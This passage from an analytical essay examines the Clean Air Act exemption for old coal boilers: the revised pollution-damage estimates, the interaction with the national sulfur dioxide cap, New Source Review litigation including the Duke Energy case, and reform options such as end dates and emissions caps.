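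The engineering figure is the better guide to hourly emissions under a rule that forced every old boiler to install a scrubber. A scrubber that removes 90% of the sulfur dioxide does so regardless of the boiler's age. The regression's average effect includes years when many exempt boilers already had scrubbers, so it understates what the equipment would have done at boilers without them. But engineering estimates that hold each plant's operation fixed don't account for plants that would have run less or closed once their owners had to pay for controls.

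### From $65 billion to $2.5 billion

Bialek and colleagues estimated the cost of the extra pollution by multiplying each county's excess sulfur dioxide emissions by a published estimate of the harm from one more ton emitted there in 2011. In their draft, the total fell from about $65 billion for 1998 to slightly above $10 billion for 2017, in 2000 dollars. They warned that applying the harm from one additional ton to such large amounts would tend to overstate the total.

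The published version estimates the damage at no more than $2.5 billion a year. Bialek and colleagues call this a conservative back-of-the-envelope calculation and attribute the damage to the same three causes as before, which are delayed retirements, more operating hours and higher emission rates. The new maximum is one twenty-sixth of the old one, even though the estimated effects on operating hours and retirement both grew by about half.

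The estimate fell while the paper was under review. The journal had already invited Bialek and colleagues to revise and resubmit the study when they posted the $65 billion estimate. Their slides still included the chart of tons and damages in February 2023, but it is missing from the list of figures in the replication files that Bialek-Gregory and colleagues released two years later. Neither the article's abstract nor the notes to those files explain the reduction.

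The draft's damages for 1998 came to about $43,000 a ton. At that rate, $2.5 billion in damages corresponds to only 58,000 tons, or 4% of the draft's excess emissions for that year. An excess that small would be hard to reconcile with the larger effect on hours. If the excess had instead stayed at 1.5 million tons, the damage per ton would have fallen to about $1,700. A lower value per ton probably explains much of the change, perhaps together with a smaller effect on hourly emissions. Allowing for the national cap on sulfur dioxide would also have lowered the total.

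Neither damage estimate subtracts the cost of cleaning up. Synapse estimates that the exemption saved owners roughly $9 billion a year. The original damage estimate of $65 billion, which its authors have since replaced, is seven times that amount, and the revised estimate of $2.5 billion is less than a third of it. The comparison is rough because the $9 billion also covers controls on nitrogen oxides, while the damage estimates cover only sulfur dioxide from boilers owned by investor-owned utilities and by commercial and industrial firms.

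Comparing cost with damage per ton gives a more stable answer. Even if each ton did only $1,700 of damage, the low end of the range above, scrubbers at large old boilers would usually have been worth EPA's estimated cost of $200 to $500 a ton. At small boilers, where the cost could reach $5,000 a ton, whether scrubbers were worth it would have depended on the site. The published figure therefore weakens the case for a scrubber at every plant much more than the case against exempting the largest plants.

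Both damage estimates also leave out other pollutants. An old boiler that runs for more hours emits more nitrogen oxides and fine particles. It also raises carbon dioxide emissions if a more efficient boiler or a gas plant would otherwise have replaced it.

### The national cap on sulfur dioxide

The most serious objection to all these tonnages is that, from 1995, power plants operated under the cap-and-trade programme Congress created in 1990. Suppose the cap is 100 tons and an exempt plant emits 20 of them. A new rule makes the plant install a scrubber, which cuts its emissions to 5 tons. The owner sells the 15 spare allowances to another utility, which switches to cheaper coal with more sulfur and emits 15 more tons, so the total is still 100.

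The same reasoning applies when the exemption keeps a boiler running for more hours or more years. The boiler needs more allowances, so some other plant must emit less. The exemption then changes which plants pollute and how much the cuts cost, but not total emissions. The Congressional Research Service raised this point about EPA's lawsuits over modified plants, warning that the resulting cuts "might be shifted to unaffected facilities".

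The strength of the objection depends on the year. The first phase of the programme, from 1995 to 1999, covered 111 power plants. According to the Congressional Research Service, their emissions fell from about 10 million tons in 1990 to 5.3 million in 1995, a cut of 4.7 million. But total emissions from coal plants fell by only about 3.6 million tons, so plants outside the programme must have emitted about 1.1 million tons more.

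Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because the whole coal fleet was running more. Coal plants ran at 59.8% of capacity in 1989, 62.8% in 1995 and 68.7% in 1998, and owners built little new capacity. But the increase shows that total emissions could still rise and fall during the first phase, which includes the draft's peak year, 1998. A cut at an exempt boiler outside the programme would have lowered the national total.

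The second phase began in 2000 and covered nearly all boilers above 25 megawatts. From then on, a cut at almost any exempt boiler freed an allowance that its owner could sell or save (bank) for a later year. During the first phase, owners had cut emissions by more than the law required, and they carried the surplus allowances into the 2000s.

Banking makes a cap on each year's emissions work more like a limit on the total over many years. If a scrubber removed a ton in 1998, another plant might have emitted that ton in 2005 instead. Emissions below the cap in a given year also don't prove that the cap had no effect, because owners may have been saving allowances they expected to need later.

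The price of an allowance is a better test of whether a cut at one plant lowers total emissions. At the peak price of $860 a ton, another owner would soon buy and use any allowance that the cut freed. The cut would lower the total when the price was at its low of one cent, because owners then had more allowances than they ever expected to need. Bialek and colleagues report that the regional trading programme that began in 2015 had limits so loose that emissions in most of the upwind states were already below the tighter budgets due in 2017. Its allowances sold for $1 to $5.

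| Period | Coverage | What a one-ton cut at an exempt boiler does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1995 | No national cap | Lowers the total by a ton |
| 1995–1999 | 111 power plants | Lowers the total if the boiler is outside the programme; otherwise frees an allowance |
| From 2000, while allowances were valuable | Nearly all boilers above 25 MW | Frees an allowance for another plant or a later year |
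| By 2015 | Regional programmes with loose limits | Lowers the total by close to a ton |

The draft's totals for 1998 to 2017 subtract nothing for this. The researchers controlled for allowance prices when they estimated how exempt boilers behaved, but when they added up the national excess, they did not account for anyone else using the allowances that cleaner boilers would have freed. For most of the 2000s, their figures are better read as pollution that the exemption moved to exempt boilers than as pollution it added nationally.

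In the 2023 slides, Bialek and colleagues describe their estimates as a lower bound because they hold coal's share of electricity generation fixed. Scrubbers at every old boiler would have made coal more expensive and shifted some generation to cleaner fuels. But the cap reduced the exemption's effect on total emissions, and could have offset nearly all of it in the years when allowances were valuable.

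The objection is much weaker against the full counterfactual, in which old plants faced the 1977 rules from the start. A cap offsets a cut only while it binds. Coal plants released around 16 million tons in 1990, and a 75% reduction would have left 4 million, well below the permanent limit of roughly 9 million tons that Congress set for power plants. The price of allowances would have collapsed, and total emissions would have fallen. Congress also set that limit when most old plants had no scrubbers. If those plants had already been cleaner, it might have set a lower limit or seen no need for one. So although the cap is a strong reason to doubt that ending the exemption in 1999 would have achieved much, it gives little reason to think that the exemption did no harm over its whole life.

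The 1990 programme set no national cap on nitrogen oxides, so extra nitrogen oxides from an exempt boiler could add to the national total even when its extra sulfur dioxide did not. The Congressional Research Service notes that plants under the programme's nitrogen oxide rules cut their emissions by 0.4 million tons by 1996, while the total from coal plants fell by only 0.1 million.

State air quality plans, which existed long before 1995, work a little like local caps. By the logic Legal Planet describes, an exempt plant that emitted most of the pollution the local air standard allowed could force stricter limits on nearby factories. The exemption would then lead partly to higher costs for those factories instead of more pollution, though this could not protect people in downwind states.

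### Where the pollution falls

The harm from a ton of sulfur dioxide depends on how many people breathe the resulting particles, so the same national total can do more or less damage depending on where it is emitted. The 1990 programme let owners trade allowances one for one across the country, regardless of location. Suppose a ton from an exempt boiler does $40,000 of harm and a ton from the plant that buys its spare allowances does $15,000. If the boiler emits 1,000 fewer tons and the other plant emits 1,000 more, total emissions stay the same but the harm falls by $25 million. A trade in the opposite direction would raise the harm by $25 million.

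The damage from a ton of excess emissions depends heavily on where it is emitted. In their draft, Bialek and colleagues estimate that the average damage per ton fell from about $43,000 in 1998 to a little over $20,000 in 2017. They used the same county-by-county values for every year, so the average fell only because the remaining excess came from counties where a ton did less harm.

The exempt boilers were probably in places where pollution did more harm than it did near the regulated ones. On average they were almost four degrees of longitude further east and more than one degree of latitude further north, closer to the crowded Northeast. (The draft's text reverses this pattern, but its table of coordinates is clear.) Moving pollution away from them would therefore tend to reduce harm even under a binding cap. The size of that benefit depends on which plants would have used the spare allowances,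 which can't be inferred from average locations.

Until 2009, the owner of an exempt boiler in the Ohio Valley paid no more to emit a ton of sulfur dioxide than the owner of a boiler in a thinly populated part of the West. A new rule then took some account of geography by effectively requiring owners in upwind states to hold two allowances for each ton emitted, doubling the cost.

### Whether strict standards for new plants backfired

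All the estimates so far compare the exemption with a rule covering every plant. Some critics go further and claim that strict standards for new plants, combined with the exemption, can leave the air dirtier than weaker standards or none. The little evidence for power plants goes against this claim.

Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue linked regulation to older power plants between 1969 and 1983. They also looked for an effect on pollution but found no correlation between plants' age and their emission rates, according to a summary by Bialek and colleagues. Regulation seems to have kept old plants in service without making the industry dirtier.

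This finding is partly explained by timing. Scrubbers became the norm only for boilers begun after September 1978, and large boilers took years to build, so for most of the study's period a plant built to replace an old boiler would probably not have had one. Stricter regulation may also have made the old plants burn cleaner coal, which would have offset some of the pollution from keeping them open. The finding is good evidence that delay did little damage in the 1970s, but much weaker evidence about the 1990s, when a typical replacement would have been far cleaner.

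In Heutel's simulations, too, a stricter standard for new boilers delayed replacement without raising emissions. The standard discouraged investment in coal boilers more than in oil and gas boilers, which emit less sulfur dioxide.

An invented example shows how a switch from coal to gas can outweigh a delay in replacing old boilers. Ten old boilers each emit 20 units of sulfur dioxide, while a new coal boiler emits 12 and a new gas boiler emits almost none. Under a weaker standard, owners replace all ten, eight with coal and two with gas, and emissions fall to 96. Under a stricter standard, they replace only seven, two with coal and five with gas. The three remaining old boilers emit 60 and the two new coal boilers emit 24, for a total of 84. The example leaves out the stricter standard's direct effect, which would also make the new coal boilers cleaner.

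Bialek and colleagues cite the same model as showing that the exemption itself raised both emissions and the survival of old plants. The finding about stricter standards depends on owners having access to a cleaner fuel. If the owners in the invented case could build only coal boilers, and still replaced seven out of ten, emissions would be 144 under the stricter standard and 120 under the weaker one. The new boilers would have to emit at least 29% less than before to make up for the three old boilers that stayed open.

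## Whether the rule on modified plants cleaned them up or discouraged repairs

Old boilers could run for 40 or 50 years only because their owners kept replacing worn-out parts. Congress had foreseen this when it made the exemption end with a major modification. The Act defines a modification broadly, as any change to the plant or how it operates that increases the amount of a pollutant it emits. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov observe in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (2007) that this definition, read literally, would cover almost any maintenance.

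EPA therefore narrowed the definition. Its regulations excluded "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement" and let owners run a plant for longer hours if they didn't physically change it. An owner who made a non-routine change lost the exemption only if emissions rose, and EPA measured a rise in two ways.

### How a repair can pass one test and fail the other

For the federal performance standards (NSPS), EPA compares a boiler's maximum hourly emissions before and after the work. For New Source Review (NSR), it compares annual emissions, and an increase of 40 tons per year of sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides is enough to require a permit.

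A hypothetical 100-megawatt boiler emits one ton of sulfur dioxide an hour at full power. Leaking steam tubes keep shutting it down, so it runs only 5,000 hours a year. The owner replaces the tubes, and the boiler then runs 6,000 hours a year.

| Test | Before | After | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest hourly emissions | 1 ton | 1 ton | No increase, so the boiler stays exempt |
| Annual emissions | 5,000 tons | 6,000 tons | Up 1,000 tons, so the owner needs a permit unless the work was routine |

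Forty extra hours a year, less than two days, would be enough to reach the annual threshold.

The hourly test hardly constrains an owner who wants to prolong a boiler's life. Most such work makes the boiler more reliable but not more powerful, according to the Congressional Research Service. The performance standards also apply if the owner spends more than half the cost of a comparable new facility, but life extension usually costs far less. The annual test, however, covers nearly any repair that prevents breakdowns. Under that test, the exemption depends mostly on what counts as "routine", and EPA decided that case by case, based on the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work.

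The annual test can also require a permit for an upgrade that makes electricity cleaner. Suppose the owner fits better turbine blades, which cut the boiler's coal use and sulfur dioxide emissions by 5% for the same output. The boiler is now cheaper to run, so the owner runs it for 5,500 hours a year instead of 5,000. Its annual emissions rise from 5,000 tons to 5,225, and the owner needs a permit. If the extra electricity replaces output from an identical boiler with the old blades, that boiler emits 500 tons less and total emissions fall by 275 tons. If it replaces output from a gas plant that emits no sulfur dioxide, the total rises by 225 tons.

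In a similar case from 2000, Detroit Edison proposed to replace failing turbine blades at two units with a new design that would have improved fuel efficiency and reliability. Bushnell and Wolfram report that an EPA regional administrator ruled this a major modification. The company went ahead only after agreeing to keep the plant's output at its earlier level. It kept the fuel savings but gave up the extra electricity, which was part of the reason for the investment.

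### Wisconsin Electric and the choice of baseline

EPA made no serious attempt to apply the permit rule to old coal plants until 1988. At the time, Wisconsin Electric had five 80-megawatt units at Port Washington, near Milwaukee, that had entered service between 1935 and 1950. One had shut down with a cracked steam drum, and the company had planned to start retiring the units in the early 1990s. Instead, it proposed spending over $80 million on new steam drums, air heaters and other major parts to keep the plant running for about 20 more years. The work would cost about $200 per kilowatt, compared with more than $1,000 for a new plant.

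EPA ruled that this was a modification, and in January 1990 a federal appeals court mostly agreed. The court found that the work was not routine and that a contrary ruling would "open vistas of indefinite immunity" for old plants. But it rejected EPA's method of predicting annual emissions, which assumed that the rebuilt plant would run continuously at full capacity.

EPA then redid the calculation with a realistic forecast. The plant had run at 29% of capacity in 1983–84, before the company discovered the cracks, and EPA expected 42% after the renovation. Nitrogen oxide emissions would rise by 813 tons a year, so the company needed a permit for them. It didn't need one for sulfur dioxide, which would fall by 8,317 tons because the company planned to burn cleaner coal and add some controls.

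The answer for sulfur dioxide depended entirely on which years EPA compared. By 1988–89, the ailing plant was running at less than 10% of capacity. Scaling EPA's emission figures in proportion to use gives these results:

| Use before | Use after | Sulfur dioxide before (tons a year) | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29%, as in 1983–84 | 100%, EPA's rejected assumption | 24,236 | About 37,900 | Up 13,700 |
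| 29%, as in 1983–84 | 42%, EPA's forecast | 24,236 | 15,919 | Down 8,317 |
| 10%, roughly as in 1988–89 | 42%, EPA's forecast | About 8,400 | 15,919 | Up 7,500 |

The modification rule had some effect on sulfur dioxide at Port Washington, even without a permit for that gas. The court had upheld EPA's finding that hourly emissions would rise at three of the units. To avoid the performance standard for sulfur dioxide, the company proposed equipment that would remove 22% of the gas at one unit and 13% at another. The third unit could not avoid the standard and would have to remove 75%.

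Owners got mixed signals. Keohane and colleagues describe the ruling as strongly favouring the industry, although the court had upheld all but one of EPA's positions. In 1992 EPA adopted a new rule for utilities that compared projected annual emissions with a two-year average from the previous five years and excluded increases caused by growing demand. According to Gattuso (2002), in *Why the New Source Review Program Needs Reform*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, EPA also assured officials that Wisconsin Electric's project was not typical and that fears of a broad crackdown were unfounded.

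### The lawsuits and the Duke Energy ruling

The government cracked down anyway. In 1998 EPA announced that it was reconsidering the allowance for growing demand, and that October the trade press reported that the agency had asked boiler manufacturers for records of work on coal units. On 3 November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utilities on EPA's behalf. By the end of 2000, the government had accused nine utilities of violations at 46 plants.

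Most of the cases were about replacing large parts, such as the tube walls that line a furnace or the equipment that heats water before it enters the boiler. At the Sammis plant in Ohio, the government cited 11 sets of modifications across seven units. The disputed work dated back to 1979, though most was from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. An owner who lost could have to install modern controls or close the plant, and pay up to $25,000 for each day of violation. Cinergy, one of the utilities, agreed to spend $1.4 billion on controls and pay $8.5 million in fines.

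EPA said controls could remove 85% of the 2.2 million tons of sulfur dioxide it expected the plants named in the lawsuits to emit in 2000. Under the national cap, other plants could have undone those cuts by using the freed allowances. EPA addressed this in its separate order to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, by requiring it to retire allowances equal to any sulfur dioxide cuts that resulted from complying.

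Duke Energy's case reached the Supreme Court. Duke ran 30 coal units at eight plants in the Carolinas, all of which entered service between 1940 and 1975. It rebuilt 29 sets of boiler tubes without permits, to make the units last longer and run for more hours each day. The government conceded that no unit's maximum hourly emissions had risen, so its case under the permit programme depended entirely on the extra hours.

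Duke won in the lower courts. The appeals court reasoned that because Congress had given "modification" a single definition, EPA had to measure an increase in emissions by the hour for permits, as it did for the performance standards. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in *Environmental Defense et al. v. Duke Energy Corp. et al* (2007). It held that a shared definition did not require EPA to use a single test, and that EPA's 1980 permit rules plainly referred to annual emissions.

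The ruling settled less than either side had hoped. It left the meaning of "routine" unchanged and sent the case back to the lower courts, where Duke could still argue that EPA was punishing 20 years of accepted practice. Rabinowitsh, in *Bringing New Source Review Back*, a law student's case note, nonetheless reads the ruling as a disguised attack on the exemption. He notes that only environmental groups had asked the Court to hear the case. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Respondent Supporting Petitioners* supported them, although EPA had by then proposed an hourly test itself.

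### Piecemeal rebuilding or ordinary repair

Enforcers argued that owners were rebuilding plants one piece at a time to keep the exemption. The Congressional Research Service found that utilities had begun to spread life-extension work over several years to fit their maintenance schedules. They had also changed what they called the work. In 1989 the editor of the trade magazine *Power Engineering* wrote that many utilities would avoid the term "life extension" because the Act could end a modified plant's exemption. Writers in the professional literature adopted phrases such as "asset management" instead.

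National figures support this account. Ageing boilers normally become less reliable and less efficient, yet coal plants ran more of the time in 1998 than in 1989, and their fuel use per unit of electricity barely changed. Owners were evidently doing a lot of work to maintain old units.

The industry didn't deny doing the work. It compared replacing boiler parts to replacing worn tires on a car, and pointed out that journals and government reports had described these projects for years without EPA objecting. *EPA's NSR Enforcement Policy* (Rivkin, Casey and DeLaquil, 2006) gives the fullest version of the legal argument. Rivkin also filed a brief in the Duke case. The paper argues that Congress meant the rule to apply only when work turned an old plant into the equivalent of a new one, and that EPA had applied it that way for about 20 years. On this account, the programme was meant to manage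 the growth of emissions, while the states controlled existing plants. The paper also argues that EPA's new reading forced owners either to guess which repairs needed a permit or to let their plants decay.

Permits were also slow. Gattuso reports that EPA took 18 months on average to process one, although the law allowed 12. An owner with a broken boiler can't wait that long for permission to fix it. Gattuso also reports that EPA had issued more than 4,000 pages of guidance on a rule of about 20 pages. The National Coal Council called the programme the "greatest current barrier to increased efficiency at existing units". In 2002, under the Bush administration, EPA itself concluded that the rule discouraged some efficiency projects.

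The enforcers have the better argument about what the rule was for. If only hourly emissions counted, an owner could replace every part of a boiler in turn and never lose the exemption. The industry can fairly complain that it lacked clear notice, but that complaint is weaker for work done after 1990. By then a court had held that replacing major parts to keep an old plant running could be a modification, and the 1989 article shows that utilities already knew of the risk. EPA's reassurances after the Wisconsin case make the complaint more sympathetic, but a dispute over $1.4 billion of missing pollution controls still doesn't look like one about ordinary maintenance.

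### What owners did when lawsuits became likely

EPA's change of policy let economists test both sides' claims, because owners had little reason to fear the rule before 1998 and much more afterwards.

Keohane and colleagues tested whether the threat of an EPA lawsuit led coal plants to cut their sulfur dioxide emissions. They first estimated what made EPA more likely to sue, using 249 plants that had at least one unit built before 1971. Their predictors covered plants' behaviour up to 1997, before owners could have been reacting to the threat. They then used monthly data from 1996 to 2000 to see whether the plants at greatest risk cut emissions more than others did from October 1998. This step included only plants in the first phase of the allowance programme, because the programme's rules for those plants stayed the same until 2000.

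Plants that were more likely to be sued cut their emissions more before the lawsuits arrived. A plant with a 28-percentage-point higher chance of a lawsuit (one standard deviation) cut its emissions by about 10% more, and a plant almost certain to be sued cut them by about a third. After the government sued, emissions at the targeted plants were 18% below their level before October 1998. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis with earlier, false start dates for the threat, which makes it less likely that emissions at the plants at higher risk of a lawsuit were already following a different trend.

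At a plant almost certain to face a lawsuit, the sulfur content of the coal fell by about 13%, which explains roughly a third of the drop in emissions. The researchers suggest that lower output explains some of the rest, which is a little puzzling because their estimate already adjusts for how much electricity each plant generated.

These cuts lowered emissions at the plants concerned, but by less than a scrubber would have, and owners could reverse them by changing coal suppliers. Because of the national cap, the cuts may not have lowered total emissions. The median chance of a lawsuit was only 7%, so the average plant cut its emissions by just a few percent.

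Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, tested whether the threat of a lawsuit discouraged investment and made plants less efficient. They compared plants without scrubbers with plants that already had them. Owners with scrubbers had much less to lose from a lawsuit, because a scrubber cost over six times as much to install and run as the next most expensive control. They found that heavier enforcement reduced capital investment at the plants without scrubbers but had no discernible effect on those plants' other inputs or emissions.

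According to the 2006 draft, capital spending at vulnerable plants was 6.1% lower than at the others between 1998 and 2002. This figure is based on the accumulated cost of each plant's land, buildings and equipment, so it probably reflects a much larger percentage cut in each year's spending. It is somewhat fragile, because plants with and without scrubbers had been on different investment paths before 1998, and the gap became statistically significant only after Bushnell and Wolfram left out the plants in the first phase of the allowance programme and adjusted for changes in output.

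The efficiency result is much firmer. It uses data on nearly 900 units from 1996 to 2004 and rules out even a 1% increase in the fuel that vulnerable units burned per kilowatt-hour. For the boiler in the earlier example, a 1% increase would add about 50 tons of sulfur dioxide a year, while a scrubber that removes 90% would cut 4,500. The industry was right that enforcement discouraged investment, but its warnings about efficiency look exaggerated, at least over five years. The damage might have been greater if investment had stayed low for longer, but investment at vulnerable plants picked up from 2001 and had caught up by 2004, after the Bush administration signalled that it would enforce the rule less strictly.

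The two studies seem to disagree about emissions, but they compared different groups of plants. Keohane and colleagues compared plants at high and low risk of a lawsuit. Bushnell and Wolfram compared all plants without scrubbers to those with them, which would make an average cut of a few percent easy to miss. The draft's main estimate for investment also excludes the plants on which Keohane and colleagues based their result.

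Evidence from factories supports the finding on investment. In *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (2004), List, Millimet and McHone studied industrial plants in New York State from 1980 to 1990. Modifying a plant generally costs more in a nonattainment area, where the permit rules are stricter. Bushnell and Wolfram report that plants in those areas were less likely to undergo modifications, while closures differed little. So the rule appears to have discouraged modifications without pushing owners to replace their plants. Factories in nonattainment areas also face other pressures, which may account for some of the difference.

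### What investors thought the rule was worth

Investors also expected enforcement to depend on who was president, with George W. Bush interpreting the rule more narrowly than Al Gore would. *Bush v. Gore and the effect of New Source Review* (Lange and Linn 2008) used changes in utilities' stock prices around the 2000 election to estimate that the average boiler was worth $38 million more under Bush.

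That is a large sum for a change in interpretation. It comes to about $150 per kilowatt if the boilers averaged about 250 megawatts, like the exempt ones in Bialek and colleagues' data. Hsu's estimate for the whole exemption at a 600-megawatt plant was $250 per kilowatt. But the election also changed the outlook for climate policy and other rules that affect coal, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well it separates the effect of NSR from the effects of those changes.

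Lange and Linn also calculated that the boilers' extra use would add 980 million tons of carbon dioxide, 19 million tons of sulfur dioxide and 5.9 million tons of nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes. These figures assume that gas plants would otherwise have supplied the electricity. The sulfur dioxide figure is the least reliable guide to national emissions because of the cap, but no national cap applied to carbon dioxide.

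The rule could raise or lower carbon dioxide emissions. A scrubber makes a boiler burn about 2% more fuel, but its running costs may also shift generation to gas. Suppose coal emits 1 ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, or 1.02 tons with a scrubber, and gas emits 0.4. Moving just over 3% of the boiler's output to gas would then cancel the scrubber's extra emissions. Chan and Zhou (2021), in *Regulatory spillover and climate co-benefits*, study this side effect of the lawsuits. Because it was unclear how strictly the rule would be enforced, they first had to model the likelihood of enforcement over time, much as Keohane and colleagues had to estimate each plant's risk.

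### Why a vague rule deters the wrong repairs

A little arithmetic explains why owners might forgo small repairs and still rebuild old plants. Suppose a repair is worth *V* to the owner, the chance that it ends the exemption is *q*, and the controls would then cost *C*. The owner goes ahead if

*V > q × C*

At $490 per kilowatt, a scrubber for a 250-megawatt boiler costs about $122 million. If *q* is 7%, the expected cost is about $8.6 million. The owner then gives up a useful $5 million repair but goes ahead with a $30 million overhaul that keeps the boiler open for decades. This is the reverse of what Congress wanted. (The 7% is borrowed from the median plant's chance of a lawsuit, so it only illustrates the point.)

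A clear rule would avoid this by setting *q* near zero for small repairs and near one for major overhauls. EPA's choice of targets followed that pattern only weakly. Keohane and colleagues found that a plant's chance of being sued rose by one percentage point for each 20% increase in average investment above the typical level, and by one point for every 1,100 tons added to its largest yearly jump in emissions. Owners who expect big projects to attract attention have a reason to split them up, and the Congressional Research Service found that they did.

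EPA was also more likely to sue plants with larger parent companies, possibly because it wanted prominent cases that would deter others. But the harm that each ton of a plant's pollution did to people downwind had no significant effect on whether EPA sued, although EPA had the data to estimate that harm. So the threat of a lawsuit was not reliably strongest where cleaning up would have helped most.

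Uncertainty over enforcement also gave owners a reason to wait. An owner who expected a more lenient administration could postpone a major project for a year or two and burn cleaner coal in the meantime. Both steps are cheap and easy to reverse, and there is evidence that owners took both. Installing a scrubber is expensive and hard to undo, so owners had little reason to do it until a court or a settlement forced them to.

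By 2015, 275 of the exempt boilers that Bialek and colleagues studied, more than a quarter, had lost their exemption and had to meet the newer standards. But the average exempt boiler had entered service in 1963, so it was 36 years old when the first lawsuits began.

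## Whether an end date, an emissions cap or a looser permit rule would close the gap

A law can narrow the cost gap between old and new plants by raising costs at old plants or lowering them at new ones. Either change would shorten the lives of old plants, but the two would affect pollution very differently.

### Ending the exemption on a fixed date

Bialek and colleagues conclude from their boiler study that legislators should be wary of exempting long-lived equipment without a well-designed end date. In the Environmental Law Institute debate, Revesz suggested tying the exemption to the depreciation period, the years over which an owner writes off the plant's cost in its accounts. Lienke suggested a standard for existing plants that starts out lenient and tightens over time.

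The date matters a great deal. In the earlier example, the old plant emits 20 pounds of sulfur dioxide per MWh, a plant with a scrubber emits 2, and an owner with a permanent exemption closes the old plant in year 40. For each MWh of yearly output, total emissions over 60 years would be:

| When the exemption ends | Emissions (pounds) |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 840 |
| Year 30 | 660 |
| Year 20 | 480 |
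| At the start | 120 |

If the exemption ends in year 30, the owner closes the plant that year, just as they would have with no rule, so the ten-year delay disappears. But the plant has already emitted 600 pounds by then, as it would have with no rule. An exemption that lasts for a plant's expected life can therefore eliminate new source bias and still leave most of the pollution.

An end date in year 20 would probably close the plant too. A retrofit paid for entirely up front would cost about $161 per MWh of yearly output at 7% interest, while putting off a new plant would save the owner only about $134.

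An end date also makes it less important what counts as a routine repair. Wisconsin Electric's renovation at Port Washington cost about $200 per kilowatt and was meant to last 20 years. Over 20 years at 7% interest, that comes to $19 per kilowatt a year, but it would be $49 if the owner had only five years to earn the money back. Few owners would rebuild a boiler that close to the end of the exemption, even if the work counted as routine repair.

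Ending the exemption on a single calendar date would be hard on owners of the newest exempt boilers, who had expected many more years of use. Revesz's depreciation rule avoids this, as long as money spent on rebuilding doesn't start a new depreciation period.

Congress never set an end date for the exemption, so there is no direct evidence of how one would have affected coal plants. The boiler study measures only the effects of an open-ended exemption. The biggest doubt is whether legislators would keep to an end date, since owners would have a strong reason to lobby for an extension as it approached.

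### A cap that covers every plant

In a post on Grist, Stavins argues for replacing New Source Review with a cap on total pollution. He says old and new plants should face the same requirements, and that trading pollution allowances would then give owners the right incentives to retire plants and build new ones, no matter how the government first distributes the allowances.

In 1990 Congress gave most of the allowances free to existing plants, but owners kept receiving them after closing a plant. According to Bialek and colleagues, the government based each plant's share on the fuel it burned from 1985 to 1987, multiplied by an emission rate and adjusted to fit the cap. Plants that didn't exist in those years received no free allowances.

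Take the earlier 100-megawatt boiler, which runs 5,000 hours a year and emits 5,000 tons of sulfur dioxide. If it burns 10 million Btu per MWh, an allocation at 1.2 pounds per million Btu gives its owner 3,000 free allowances a year. The owner must buy the other 2,000. At $200 an allowance, the two possible rules on closure work out like this:

| | Owner keeps free allowances after closure | Owner loses them |
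| --- | --- | --- |
| Saved by no longer buying allowances | $400,000 a year | $400,000 a year |
| Earned by selling free allowances | $600,000 a year | Nothing |
| Total gain from closing | $1 million a year | $400,000 a year |

If owners lost their allowances when they closed a plant, this plant would in effect earn $600,000 a year, or $1.20 per MWh, for staying open. If its running costs rose by $1 per MWh each year, that would delay closure by about 14 months. At the peak allowance price of $860, the delay would be more than five years.

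An exemption from the scrubber requirement has the same flaw as allowances that end when a plant closes, because the owner has to keep the plant running to benefit. Free allowances that continued after closure could be just as generous to the company, but would give it no reason to keep an old boiler.

Free allowances don't give existing plants lower running costs than newcomers. When an existing plant emits another ton, it uses up an allowance its owner could have sold, so the owner gives up as much money as a newcomer pays to buy one. Newcomers might still call free allowances for their rivals unfair.

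Congress added the 1990 cap but left New Source Review in place, so the programme didn't test Stavins's proposal. New boilers needed both a scrubber and allowances. Exempt boilers kept their advantage of around 1,000 operating hours a year until about 2010, after 15 years of trading, so a cap alongside the exemption did not close the gap. Replacing the scrubber requirement with a cap would have had a better chance, since owners of new plants could then have chosen the cheapest way to cut emissions, as owners of old plants could.

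An emissions cap would also have needed to be tight. Allowances sold for $1 to $5 after 2015, which gave owners almost no reason to cut emissions. And a cap alone would have let new plants run without scrubbers.

### Limits on existing plants

The Clean Air Act still prevents EPA from setting national performance standards for old plants' sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions, as Revesz and Lienke explained in Power Magazine. The agency has had to regulate those plants through other parts of the law.

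The evidence is strongest for state limits. The boiler study found that exempt boilers had a much smaller advantage where those limits were strict. This supports the original plan of leaving old plants to the states, but only where states set strict limits.

EPA deals with pollution that crosses state borders through the good neighbor provision. It adopted a statewide trading approach in the 1990s, but litigation over that approach lasted until the Supreme Court upheld it in 2014. The rule then in force covered about 27 states. Bumpers said in the Environmental Law Institute debate that the rule included steps EPA had rejected 20 years earlier. The delay did a lot of harm because old plants could keep polluting their neighbours during the litigation.

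Standards for mercury and other toxic pollutants also apply to old plants. In 1990 Congress partly exempted power plants from these standards by requiring EPA to decide first whether regulating them was "necessary and appropriate". It did so partly because many people expected the new cap to lead owners to install scrubbers, which would also remove some of the toxic pollutants. A court struck down EPA's first mercury rule because the agency had used the wrong section of the Act, and EPA issued another in 2012.

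Bumpers expected the 2012 mercury rule to have a dramatic effect on many plants' survival. He predicted that about 100 of the country's 330 gigawatts of coal capacity would retire by 2025, but he also attributed the retirements to cheap gas and the plants' age and inefficiency. Revesz said it was unclear how many of the closures already under way were due to the rules and how many to gas prices. The retirements therefore don't measure how well the mercury rule worked on its own.

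Bialek and colleagues point out that owners of exempt plants face more uncertainty because the next rule may have no exemption and be very hard for an old plant to meet. That risk partly offsets the advantage of being old. But relying on it lets the pollution continue until the next rule, which took decades to come for some old plants.

### A looser test for modified plants

Industry has long wanted a looser test for which changes end a plant's exemption. EPA's list of alleged violations "reads like a maintenance department's to-do list", according to a critical article in Power Magazine. In *EPA's New Source Review Program* (2017), Art Fraas, John Graham and Jeffrey Holmstead, all former federal officials, also pressed for changes. Critics of the exemption agree with these reformers that strict rules for new plants can prolong the lives of old ones, a point for which Bialek and colleagues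 cite the 2017 article.

The George W. Bush administration tried several changes in rules from 2002 and 2003, which Potts lists. One let an owner accept a limit on a whole plant's annual emissions and then change equipment freely as long as the plant stayed under it. This avoids arguments over individual repairs, but the limit is based on the plant's recent emissions, so a plant without pollution controls gets a high limit.

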